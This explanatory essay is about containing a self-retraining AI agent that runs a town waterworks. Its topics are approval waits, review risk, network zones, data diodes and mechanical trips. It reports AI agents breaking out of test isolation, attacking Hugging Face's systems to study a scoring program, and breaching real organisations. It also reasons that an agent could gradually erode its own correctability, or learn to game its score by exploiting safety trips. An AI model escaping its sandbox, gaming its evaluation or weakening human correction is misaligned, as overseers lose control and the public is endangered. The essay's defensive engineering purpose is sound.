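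Critics thought the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI. Six waits would then add up to 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. He regards both assumptions as generous. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called even the proposed legal waiting periods "too fast", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

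Another objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps the rule. Work on alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), security and safety is exempt, and techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic decides what counts. The essay mentions that an outside evaluator could judge what counts, but it doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or to publishing a log of how Anthropic used the model. Amodei wrote in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This weakness is more basic than the length of the wait, because a 90-day wait would have it too. A wait is also only as useful as the checks made during it. During its week without authority, the waterworks candidate produces commands that an engineer can compare with the old version's.

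Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to any case-by-case approval. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approval could give companies an assurance of safety that means little. This problem is serious for a general-purpose model with access to a company's research, but less so for an agent that sets pump speeds and a chlorine dose, because the utility can specify what would count as harm and test for it. Each new permission the utility grants the agent makes harm harder to specify and test for.

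### How small risks add up

Let p be the chance that a given change is harmful and still passes review. If n changes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A review process that looks excellent on any single change will more likely than not let something harmful through over 1,000 changes. If each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting something harmful past review, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 changes is 63%.

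| Arrangement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, each reviewed separately | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 63% |
| The same changes in 100 batches of ten, with a 1-in-1,000 risk per batch | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 9.5% |
| One change a week for a year | 1 − 0.999⁵² | 5.1% |
| One change a month for a year | 1 − 0.999¹² | 1.2% |
| 1,000 changes, with rollback preventing lasting harm from 80% of the harmful ones that pass | 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ | 18% |

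The 9.5% figure for batching is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers check a batch of ten changes so well that its total risk is no higher than that of a single change. If they take only the same care over each change as before, the risk stays at 63%, since batching alone does not make any change safer. Batching can help reviewers reach the higher standard by giving them more time and letting them test the changes together, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the ten caused a fault.

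Making changes less often reduces the risk in a given year. At one change a week, the utility would take 19 years to make 1,000 changes, while an agent that saved three scripts a day would take 11 months. The monthly figure assumes that a monthly retraining is no riskier than a weekly one, which may be optimistic because the agent learns from more data at once.

The utility can't easily confirm that p is as low as 1 in 1,000 either. That would be the rate if, for example, one change in ten were harmful and reviewers missed one harmful change in 100. The utility could test the reviewers by planting faulty candidates among the real ones, but the reviewers would have to catch about 300 in a row before the utility could be 95% confident that they miss no more than one in 100. A small utility would probably need to share this work with several others.

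The formula also assumes that changes are harmful independently of one another, which is doubtful. If a stuck sensor corrupts several weeks of training, the harmful changes will come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is then lower than the formula gives for the same p. Harmful combinations, however, raise the risk. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 changes. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful together, the chance of at least one harmful pair would be 39%, even if every change were harmless alone.

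### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback shortens the time a harmful change is in use, but it doesn't stop the change from passing review. So it helps most when harm builds slowly and someone is watching for it. The 80% in the table is invented, and a utility would have to work out its own figure from how quickly its sensors and staff detect problems.

A rollback has to restore every part of the agent. If an engineer restores last month's parameters but leaves this month's notes and scripts, the plant will run a combination that nobody has tested. The utility should also keep more than one old version. A fault that takes three months to notice is already present in the last dozen weekly versions, so restoring last week's version won't remove it.

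The utility cannot reverse some effects of a faulty version. People have already drunk the water, and a password that the agent sent to another computer is still there. The week's sensor records were collected while the faulty version controlled the plant, so retraining on them may lead the restored version to behave the same way. Engineers should remove or mark these records before the next retraining. The old version may also no longer fit the plant if the utility has replaced a pump since approving it.

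### Proof instead of testing

Since tests can miss things, a utility might prefer a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes this demand of itself. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility u. Part of the program then searches for a proof that

E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | keep searching]

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side allows for any better rewrite that the machine might find later, so it won't accept a small gain that would block a larger one.

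The waterworks could not write the axioms, because they would have to describe the pipes, the weather and the habits of everyone in town. A proof from a wrong description would establish nothing about the real town. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, so the search could outlast the plant. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some good rewrites could never pass, because any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Finally, the proof is about u rather than safety, so if u gave too much weight to saving chemicals, the machine could correctly prove that a rewrite was an improvement and still make the water worse.

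A more modest aim would be a checker that reads any script and always reports correctly whether it will ever order a dose above the limit. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 rules this out. If such a checker existed, someone could write a script that runs the checker on the script's own text, then orders an excessive dose if the checker predicts it won't and does nothing if the checker predicts it will. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

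The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A utility doesn't need such a checker, because it can use one that rejects any script it can't analyse. The only drawback is that some safe scripts will be rejected too.

### Changes that make correction harder

The approval procedure mostly tests a candidate's current behaviour, but a change can leave that behaviour intact and still make the system harder to correct later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls the underlying conflict the "utility-learning tension", meaning that changes that raise a system's utility can destroy the conditions it needs to keep learning from feedback.

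They give the example of a system that learns from task reward and from human correction. One way to write its update is

θ′ = θ + a·g_task + b·g_correction

where the g terms are the adjustments that each kind of feedback calls for, and a and b are their weights. If correction tends to lower the reward, edits that increase reward may shrink b towards zero. The system still performs well and goes on improving at its task, but the same amount of correction moves it less and less. It does not need any wish to resist. At the waterworks this could happen through the choice of training records. Weeks in which operators overrode the agent may have poor scores, and if it leaves those records out, it stops learning from the overrides.

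Wang and colleagues also rely on an earlier theorem of theirs. It holds that guarantees of learning, whatever the data look like, survive self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the system could turn itself into. Capacity means, roughly, how many different patterns a model can fit. A standard textbook bound shows why it matters. If a system chooses among N possible rules and people label m situations as right or wrong, then with probability 1 − δ every rule's error rate on new situations of the same kind is within

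ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2m )

of its error rate on the labelled ones. With 500 labelled situations, 1,000 possible rules and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points. If self-edits expand the choice to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, it is 83 points, and the labels guarantee almost nothing. The system could satisfy all 500 corrections as special cases and act as before everywhere else.

Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that learning will fail. Large neural networks have enormous capacity and often generalise well anyway. Wang and colleagues support their argument with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated it on deployed systems. But other researchers have found that ordinary neural networks can lose the ability to learn when training continues for a long time. Wang and colleagues propose several remedies, including tests of how sensitive a system is to a batch of corrections. The utility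 could add such a test to its procedure by giving a copy of each candidate the same 50 corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes in similar situations that the corrections did not cover. If the effect falls from version to version, the engineer should refuse to sign, even if the plant is running better than it ever has.

### What bounded systems can still prove

Proof becomes practical when the utility limits what the agent can do. Suppose a small program outside the agent's reach replaces any requested dose d with

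d′ = min(max(d, d_min), d_max)

Whatever d is, d′ lies between d_min and d_max. The proof takes one line and holds for Π₀, Π₅₂ and any later version, because it assumes nothing about the agent. Engineers can use a similar argument to prove a limit on how fast the dose may change.

They can also check every case a simple controller covers. If the agent could change only a table that gives a pump speed for each of 50 tank levels, 24 hours of the day and 20 ranges of flow, the table would have 24,000 entries, and a computer could check them all against the permitted range in moments. They can check scripts in a similar way if the utility allows only a small language with no unbounded loops and a short list of commands.

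These proofs about commands hold only while every command passes through the program that enforces the limit. If the agent can reach the dosing pump by another network route, it can order a dose that the program never checks.

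## Separate the AI from critical systems on the network

Engineers block unwanted routes to equipment such as the dosing pump by segmenting the network, which means dividing it into zones and letting traffic pass between them only through a few controlled points. On an undivided ("flat") network of 20 devices, each device can send messages to the other 19, which makes 380 paths. If the utility splits the network into four zones of five devices, 80 paths remain inside the zones, and a path between zones exists only if somebody has permitted it. An engineer can then properly examine the few permitted paths between zones, which nobody could do for all 380 paths on the flat network.

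### What the agent can reach

The work has four steps:

1. List everything the agent can affect, whether directly or through another system or a person.
2. Rank the items on the list by the worst physical result.
3. Group them into zones.
4. Define each permitted crossing between zones and block everything else.

It helps to draw the list as a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can change what B does. The agent can reach anything that a chain of arrows connects it to, however long the chain. Suppose the waterworks agent cannot access the valve controllers but can write to the database of past readings. If an engineer opens reports from that database on the same laptop used to program the controllers, the controllers are three arrows away from the agent. An operator who types the agent's suggestions into the control screen is also part of a chain.

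Old network diagrams usually omit some connections. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, gives the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no diagram. It also describes a contractor who connects to a flat network to service one machine and can then reach all the others.

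| What the agent might reach | Worst physical result |
|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | Any result below, with the limits on dose and speed removed |
| Dosing controller | Far too much chlorine for the whole town, or none |
| Pump and valve controllers | An overflowing tank, or pressure low enough to draw groundwater into the mains |
| Sensor readings | Staff and controllers act on false figures |
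| Database of past readings | Retraining on bad data, and a slow drift in the dose |
| Billing system | None |

The laptop ranks first because it can reprogram everything else. The ranking deliberately ignores how likely the agent is to misuse a connection, because an engineer can only judge the current version, and the utility may replace it within days.

For each connection, the engineer should record which side may open it, what data may pass, how often, and what the plant does if it fails. The NCSC also asks for a business case that names a senior person responsible for the risk and considers whether the plant will come to depend on the connection.

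### Purdue levels, zones and conduits

The Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s, sorts an industrial site's computers by how close they are to the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it to show where different kinds of AI usually belong.

| Level | At the waterworks | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | None of its own; supplies data for training models |
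| 1: local controllers | The small computers that run each pump | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, planning | Language models and agents, typically working on exported data |

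The waterworks agent doesn't fit this pattern, because it is a language model whose commands take effect at level 1.

A device's level doesn't show how much harm it could do. The controllers for the dosing pump and the office heating are both at level 1. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, deals with this by grouping equipment with similar security needs into zones. A controlled path between two zones is called a conduit. The dosing and heating controllers would go into different zones, perhaps with no conduit between them. Engineers can also restrict traffic inside a zone, so that a chlorine sensor can send readings only to its own controller.

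The standard's security levels range from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources. The levels were written with human attackers in mind, so the utility has to decide which kind of attacker its agent most resembles. After the incidents of 2026, level 1 would be hard to justify for any agent built on a leading model.

Many sites put a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the control network and everything else. Connections from both sides end there. The NCSC advises starting every connection from inside the control network. An outside computer can leave a message in the DMZ for the control network to fetch.

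### Four barriers and how they fail

| Barrier | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall with default denial | Software rules that list permitted traffic and block the rest | A wrong rule, an unpatched flaw, or a harmful command inside permitted traffic |
| Proxy with an allowed list | A program that makes requests for the agent, and only to listed destinations | A listed destination passes messages on, or the list grows and nobody prunes it |
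| Data diode | Hardware that can carry signals in one direction only | Bad data travels in the permitted direction, or somebody runs a second cable around it |
| Air gap | The absence of any network connection | People carry files, laptops or updates across, or forget about a radio link |

A simple firewall checks addresses and the type of connection. It can establish that a message is going from the agent to the dosing controller, but not whether the message asks for 1 milligram of chlorine per litre or 10. More elaborate firewalls read the command itself, so they can let the agent read settings but not change them. If the traffic is encrypted, such a firewall has to decrypt it first, and anyone who takes over the firewall can then read or alter everything that passes through it.

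A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. No change of settings can reverse it, so an administrator can't do so by mistake. But the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, so senders usually send each message more than once. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, sending three copies of each reduces the loss to one in a million. The NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction of data, and that something else has to check the content.

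An air gap is in theory the strongest of the four, but it depends heavily on people's habits because staff still have to install updates and collect records. A gap with no link at all also stops alarms from alerting people elsewhere to a fault.

### Official advice

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions because these models can produce plausible but false information. Whether a decision affects safety depends on the surrounding equipment. Every chlorine dose the agent picks is a safety decision if it goes straight into the water, but if independent equipment keeps the dose within a safe range, the agent's choice mostly affects how much the utility spends on chlorine.

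The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access back in. They also suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and whether the operator can turn off its AI features.

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries went further in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The waterworks breaks the second rule. For high-risk agents, they recommend separate domains and no write access to logs. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a component that an agent trusts, uses permissions that nobody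 has rechecked, and moves on to neighbouring agents because the network between them is poorly divided. A check at start-up is weaker still for an agent that writes new scripts during the day. The agencies close by advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

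On 20 August 2026, after several AI agents had acted outside their tests, the NCSC published interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it advised organisations to separate, where possible, the place where the agent runs its actions, the supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. At the waterworks, if the agent's scripts run on the same server as the model and the stored passwords, a script that gets past its limits can reach both. If they are on separate machines, a firewall can block almost everything between them except prompts and replies.

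Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes two four-level isolation scales from the NCSC's advice. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with all tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice. It also suggests having a proxy add passwords to the agent's requests, so that the agent can use a service without ever holding the password. Because agents may find weaknesses in any one control, it recommends several layers of isolation.

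### The waterworks in zones

The utility could arrange its network like this:

```
INTERNET: weather forecasts, electricity prices
      |
      |  proxy with an allowed list
      v
AGENT ZONE: harness and scripts | model | training
      ^                              |
      |  data diode:                 |  narrow channel:
      |  readings out                |  two numbers in
      |                              v
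CONTROL ZONE: controllers, operators' screens
      |
      |
PROTECTION ZONE: independent limits and trips
```

The harness, the model and the training program run on separate machines, with firewalls between them. The diode delivers readings separately to the agent and to the program that scores it. The equipment in the protection zone works even if every barrier above it fails.

The agent can send only a pump speed and a chlorine dose into the control zone. Suppose the speed is a whole percentage from 40 to 90 and the dose lies between 0.80 and 2.00 milligrams per litre, in steps of 0.05. That gives 51 speeds and 25 doses, or 1,275 possible messages, and an engineer can run all of them through a simulation of the plant. The channel applies these rules:

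- It discards any message that is not exactly two numbers in the agreed format and range.
- It discards any message that would change the speed by more than 5 percentage points or the dose by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre.
- It accepts one message every 15 minutes.
- If an hour passes without a valid message, the controllers go back to conventional automation.

The limits on change are necessary because a series of individually safe messages can still do damage. Pumps that swing between 40% and 90% all day will wear out, and the pressure surges could burst a main.

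A channel this narrow carries very little information. With 1,275 possibilities, each message holds about 10.3 bits, and 96 messages a day come to about 124 bytes, which is less than one text message. The equipment on the other side treats the numbers as settings and never runs them as a program. The weekly retraining therefore stays within the agent zone, and no software the agent writes enters the control zone.

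The NCSC warns against using a diode in each direction when software on the trusted side has to process untrusted content, because a flaw in that software would open the trusted side to attack. This design has a similar weakness because it combines a diode out with a channel in. A small dedicated circuit should therefore check the format and range of the two numbers before any computer in the control zone reads them. This check is feasible for two numbers but would be very hard for free text or scripts.

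The agent's written explanations should go to a separate screen outside the control zone. An operator may act on them, so they are another way for the agent to affect critical systems, and a filter that checks numbers won't stop persuasive text.

### What separation costs

A diode alone is not enough when an AI has to control something, because the AI must read the state of the plant, choose a setting, send it, and read the result. A diode pointing out of the plant lets the AI see the chlorine level but not change it, while one pointing in lets it set the dose but not see the effect on the water. If the AI has a path in both directions, the inward path can carry harmful commands and needs its own checks.

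A data diode is enough for an agent that only monitors a system. The agent could, for example, predict when a pump will fail or recommend a dose for an operator to enter by hand. A cautious utility might well give the agent no more access than this, but staff would then have to enter settings day and night.

Separation also makes the agent slower to respond. If the pumps can raise the water level by 10% of the tank's height in an hour, it can rise by 2.5% in the 15 minutes between messages, so the utility has to set the tank's upper limit at least that far below overflow. Tank levels and chlorine usually change slowly enough for this to work. A burst main needs a faster response, so the local controllers have to handle it without the agent.

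The utility may mind the loss of usefulness more. The agent can't try an unusual pump speed that would save electricity, open a valve to help with a repair, or query a controller for details the diode doesn't send. Each new function needs its own message format, limits and tests. A model that runs on site may be less capable than one in a vendor's cloud, and the vendor may have to send an engineer instead of logging in remotely. Eventually someone will want to bypass the channel for one of these reasons, and the written business case gives the utility a chance to refuse.

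The same barriers help against human attackers, so the money isn't wasted even if the agent never misbehaves. In August 2026, hackers with possible links to Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). During a similar attack, the utility could cut every connection except the diode, so staff elsewhere could still see the readings.

### How separation has failed

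Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an air gap failing. Its makers had already used it against the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, but the worm almost certainly crossed the gap on removable drives. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers but did little harm to most of them, because its makers had written it to act only on one particular arrangement of equipment. The air gap did nothing to limit the damage once somebody had carried the worm across. The waterworks should therefore list every memory stick and maintenance laptop as a crossing.

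The AI incidents of 2026 that companies and researchers have described in most detail happened during tests. In July, OpenAI was running a cyber-security evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Isolation had failed both between the agents and around them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* notes that OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face's production database.

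The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. An early account, Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), said the models broke out to steal the answers to their test. METR later found that the attack seemed mainly meant to learn how the scoring program worked. Both aims are narrow, which probably limited the damage more than any barrier did. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including this attack, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

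On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The test environments should have kept the models away from real systems but were misconfigured. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic said that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, which prevented repeats but could not undo the breaches. Configuration mistakes are a more ordinary danger than an ingenious escape by an AI, and a small utility is at least as likely to make them as an AI company.

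In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, almost no network boundary separated the agents from outside systems. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and given the agents unrestricted internet access, so it relied largely on the agents to keep to their tasks. In 10 test runs, agents took 19 actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The project's human maintainer caught it, and researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. The tests are weak evidence for the view, reported by ICAEW, that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are highly capable, because the most important technical barriers were missing.

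In two of these cases, people outside the testing organisation noticed or stopped what the agents were doing. If the waterworks failed, a town's residents would likewise be the ones to notice, and they might do so only when they fell ill. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said after the incidents that relying on "detection alone after the fact" would not be enough.

Allens advises organisations to treat AI test environments as high risk and to design everything as if something will get around it. The waterworks' test computer runs each Sunday's candidate, the version the utility knows least about, but it may get the weakest protection because it controls no pumps. The test computer should have its own zone with no route to the control zone. The engineer should also check this separation by logging in to the test computer and trying every connection that should be closed.

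## Put older mechanical and software protections next to the machinery

Network barriers can fail, so the waterworks also needs devices beside the machinery that limit what a harmful command can do. For example, a spring-loaded valve on the water main opens at a set pressure, whether the pressure was caused by the agent, an intruder, a tired operator or a blockage further down the pipe. The agent cannot send commands to the valve, however many times it retrains itself.

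Nobody can list every command that Π₅₂ might send, but an engineer can list the physical results that would hurt people, such as too much chlorine, too little pressure or a flooded pump room. A device that limits one of those results works even against commands that nobody thought of. It has to act directly on the machinery, because a limit that works by signalling the agent's own controller to slow down is only as reliable as that controller.

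### Devices that need no program

The cheapest protection against an overdose is a small dosing pump. If the plant treats 40 litres of water a second, or 144 cubic metres an hour, the highest dose the utility allows, 2 milligrams per litre, takes 288 grams of chlorine an hour. A pump that can deliver only 300 grams an hour at full stroke cannot raise the dose above 2.1 milligrams per litre at that flow, whatever command it receives.

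At a quarter of that flow, however, the same pump could give 8.3 milligrams per litre. The engineer can prevent this by fitting the pipe with a paddle that closes an electrical contact only when enough water is moving, and wiring the contact into the dosing pump's power supply. If the paddle needs at least 30 litres a second, the highest possible dose is 2.8 milligrams per litre, but the plant can no longer treat water more slowly than that. The calculation assumes that staff always fill the chemical tank with solution of the same strength, so the utility has to check deliveries.

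A relief valve protects the pipes. A spring holds a disc over an opening, and the disc lifts when the water pushes harder than the spring. With an opening of 5 square centimetres and a spring force of 400 newtons, the disc lifts at 8 bar. Rust can seal the valve shut, and if the valve is too small to pass all the water the pumps can deliver, the pressure will keep rising after it opens.

An overspeed governor does a similar job for an engine, such as the diesel that drives the waterworks' standby pump. Weights on the spinning shaft pull outwards against a spring. The pull grows with the square of the speed, so running 10% too fast increases it by 21%. At a set speed, the weights release a lever that cuts off the fuel.

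A float switch opens or closes a contact when water lifts it. It usually works with a relay, an electrically operated switch. In a hard-wired trip, current flows through the float switch to the relay, which keeps the motor's power connected while that current flows. When the float switch opens the circuit, the motor stops, whatever speed the agent has requested. A broken wire or failed power supply also stops the motor, so the most common faults have the same effect as a trip. However, the relay's contacts can weld together, and the motor then keeps running even when the float switch opens the circuit.

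Some protective devices contain a program that engineers occasionally need to change. A key switch on the front of the device can block changes until somebody turns the key. The switch is most reliable if it physically disconnects the circuit that writes to the memory. On some controllers, software checks the key's position and allows or blocks changes accordingly, so malicious code in that software could allow changes regardless of the key's position.

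### How early a trip must act

A trip has to act before the limit, because machinery takes time to respond. The hilltop tank fills so slowly that this hardly matters, but the plant also has a small balancing tank from which the large pumps draw treated water. It has a floor area of 2 square metres. If the pumps stop while 40 litres a second keep arriving, the level rises 2 centimetres a second. The float switch and relay take 1 second to respond, and the inlet valve takes 15 seconds to close:

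margin = 2 cm/s × (1 s + 15 s) = 32 cm

The trip must therefore be at least 32 cm below the rim. This assumes the valve passes the full flow until it shuts. Many valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly shut, so an engineer would use this figure rather than the 17 cm the water would rise if the flow fell evenly as the valve closed, and would add a margin for waves and a badly placed float.

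The slow valve is the better choice, even though a valve that closed in 1 second would need a margin of only 4 cm. Stopping water that abruptly causes a pressure surge, which can reach about 10 bar in a long steel pipe if the water was moving at 1 metre a second.

The inlet pipe lets the level in the tank rise by at most 2 centimetres a second. This limit still holds when the agent's behaviour changes, whereas a later version could exceed the fastest rise recorded under earlier ones. Somebody has to repeat the calculation if the utility fits a larger inlet pipe.

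### A safety system with its own logic

Some dangers are too complicated for a spring or a float to handle. A safety instrumented system handles these with separate sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring a process to its safe state. At the waterworks, three chlorine analysers could feed a small controller that cuts power to the dosing pump when at least two of them read above 3 milligrams per litre. A single faulty analyser then can't stop the chlorine by mistake or prevent a necessary shutdown.

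The agent should not rely on the same three analysers as the safety system, because a fault in them could cause the agent to overdose the water and also prevent the safety system from detecting the overdose.

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology, which is a good reason to keep AI out of the safety controller. They also suggest that operators can move from fixed software safety thresholds to anomaly detection as their processes mature, which is more doubtful. A learned detector may notice faults that a fixed value misses, but an engineer can't check it as thoroughly as a rule that compares three readings with the number 3. The utility could add a detector alongside the rule but shouldn't replace the rule with it.

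### A simple controller behind the complex one

A trip that stops the pumps may cause the town a different problem. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, keeps the plant running. It uses a small decision program to choose between a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers have verified.

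Let x be the present state of the plant, and let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The complex controller proposes a command u_c and the simple one proposes u_s. The decision program follows one rule:

- If every state that could follow u_c lies in R, use u_c.
- Otherwise, use u_s.

If the plant starts in R, it stays there, because the program accepts u_c only after checking that the next state is in R. If the program rejects u_c, the simple controller keeps the plant in R, by the definition of R. Like the proof for the dose limit, this proof assumes nothing about the controller being restrained.

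For the balancing tank, the simple controller could be a short program that closes the inlet valve at a set level and otherwise runs the pumps at a fixed speed. R then consists of all levels at least 32 cm below the rim. If the decision program checks the level every 5 seconds, the water can rise 10 cm between checks, so the program has to hand over to the simple controller at 42 cm below the rim.

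Simplex can also use old software as the backup. The Boeing 777 has backup flight-control rules derived from those of the older 747, which pilots had flown for decades. The waterworks could similarly keep the conventional automation it used before installing the agent, provided engineers verify it against the current plant.

If the engineers leave low pressure out of the limits, however, even a flawless decision program will let the agent drain the mains. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that flawed requirements have caused nearly all accidents involving software, rather than code that failed to meet its requirements. An engineer should also decide when the agent gets control back after a handover, because an automatic return could leave the two controllers alternating all night.

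### How often a trip fails

Safety devices fail too, and some failures give no sign until the device has to act. A float that has rusted in place looks the same as one that works. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose it happens to a trip device at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and the utility tests the device once a year, or every T = 8,760 hours. The chance that the device has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. The average of λt over the year is the average probability of failure on demand:

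PFD ≈ λT / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The device would therefore fail to act in about 1 of every 114 emergencies that occur at random times, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 114. If the balancing tank would otherwise overflow once every 10 years, it would overflow about once every 1,140 years with the device.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
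| One device, tested yearly | 0.0088 | 114 times |
| One device, tested monthly | 0.00073 | 1,370 times |
| Two devices, tested yearly, failing independently | 0.00010 | 9,800 times |
| Two devices, tested yearly, with 10% of failures disabling both | 0.00096 | 1,040 times |

A second device adds far less protection in practice than in theory, because one hard frost or one careless technician can disable both. A float switch and a pressure sensor share fewer weaknesses than two float switches do.

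The calculation also assumes that emergencies are rare, but a self-adapting agent could make them frequent. If its score doesn't penalise trips, the agent may learn to slow the large pumps whenever electricity is expensive and let the float switch close the inlet every day. Almost every dangerous failure of the switch would then cause an overflow within a day, before the yearly test could reveal it. At 2 failures per million hours, that means an overflow about every 57 years instead of every 1,140. The utility should therefore record each trip and treat repeated trips as a reason to restore an earlier version of the agent.

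More fundamentally, λ comes from counts of parts that wore out or broke at random, so it doesn't account for an opponent who looks for conditions in which the device doesn't work and then creates them. If a sequence of permitted commands defeats the trip, an opponent who knows it succeeds every time. Testing the device more often doesn't help, because it passes every test. Retraining could lead the AI system to use such a sequence without anyone intending it, if doing so raised its score.

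### Therac-25: one fault in two machines

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In March 1983 the company's safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion, but the analysis left out programming errors. Only eleven of the machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how they gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of those patients died.

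The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

In the accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered the wrong type of beam and corrected it within 8 seconds. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for corrections only in the first moments of that period. The screen showed the new choice, and a turntable that shaped the beam moved to match it, but the beam itself kept the settings for the old one. The software apparently did not check for such a mismatch.

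The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. A physicist discovered this after the accidents, when he noticed that certain ways of editing the prescription, common among new students, coincided with blown fuses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was a nuisance but hurt nobody. The two machines differed in other ways too, but few accident records come closer to a controlled comparison of software and hardware protection.

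AECL first told hospitals to pull the cap off the key used for corrections and tape its contacts open. Another overdose followed in January 1987, from a different software fault. The FDA then asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit, independent of the software, to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Fixing one error at a time would not have been enough because, as Leveson and Turner write, "There is always another software bug." They conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

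Thirty years later, Leveson found that software still often replaced hardware backups in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and often controlled the backups that remained. A utility might make the same mistake when it buys an AI agent, because new digital controls sold with it may make the old relays look redundant, which is how AECL described an interlock that a Vancouver clinic had added to its own Therac-25.

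The overdose also saturated the chambers that measured the machine's radiation, so they gave a low reading. Some chlorine analysers have a similar weakness. They add a dye that turns pink in chlorinated water, but a very high level of chlorine can bleach the dye and lower the reading. At the waterworks, at least one analyser in the safety system should measure chlorine by another method.

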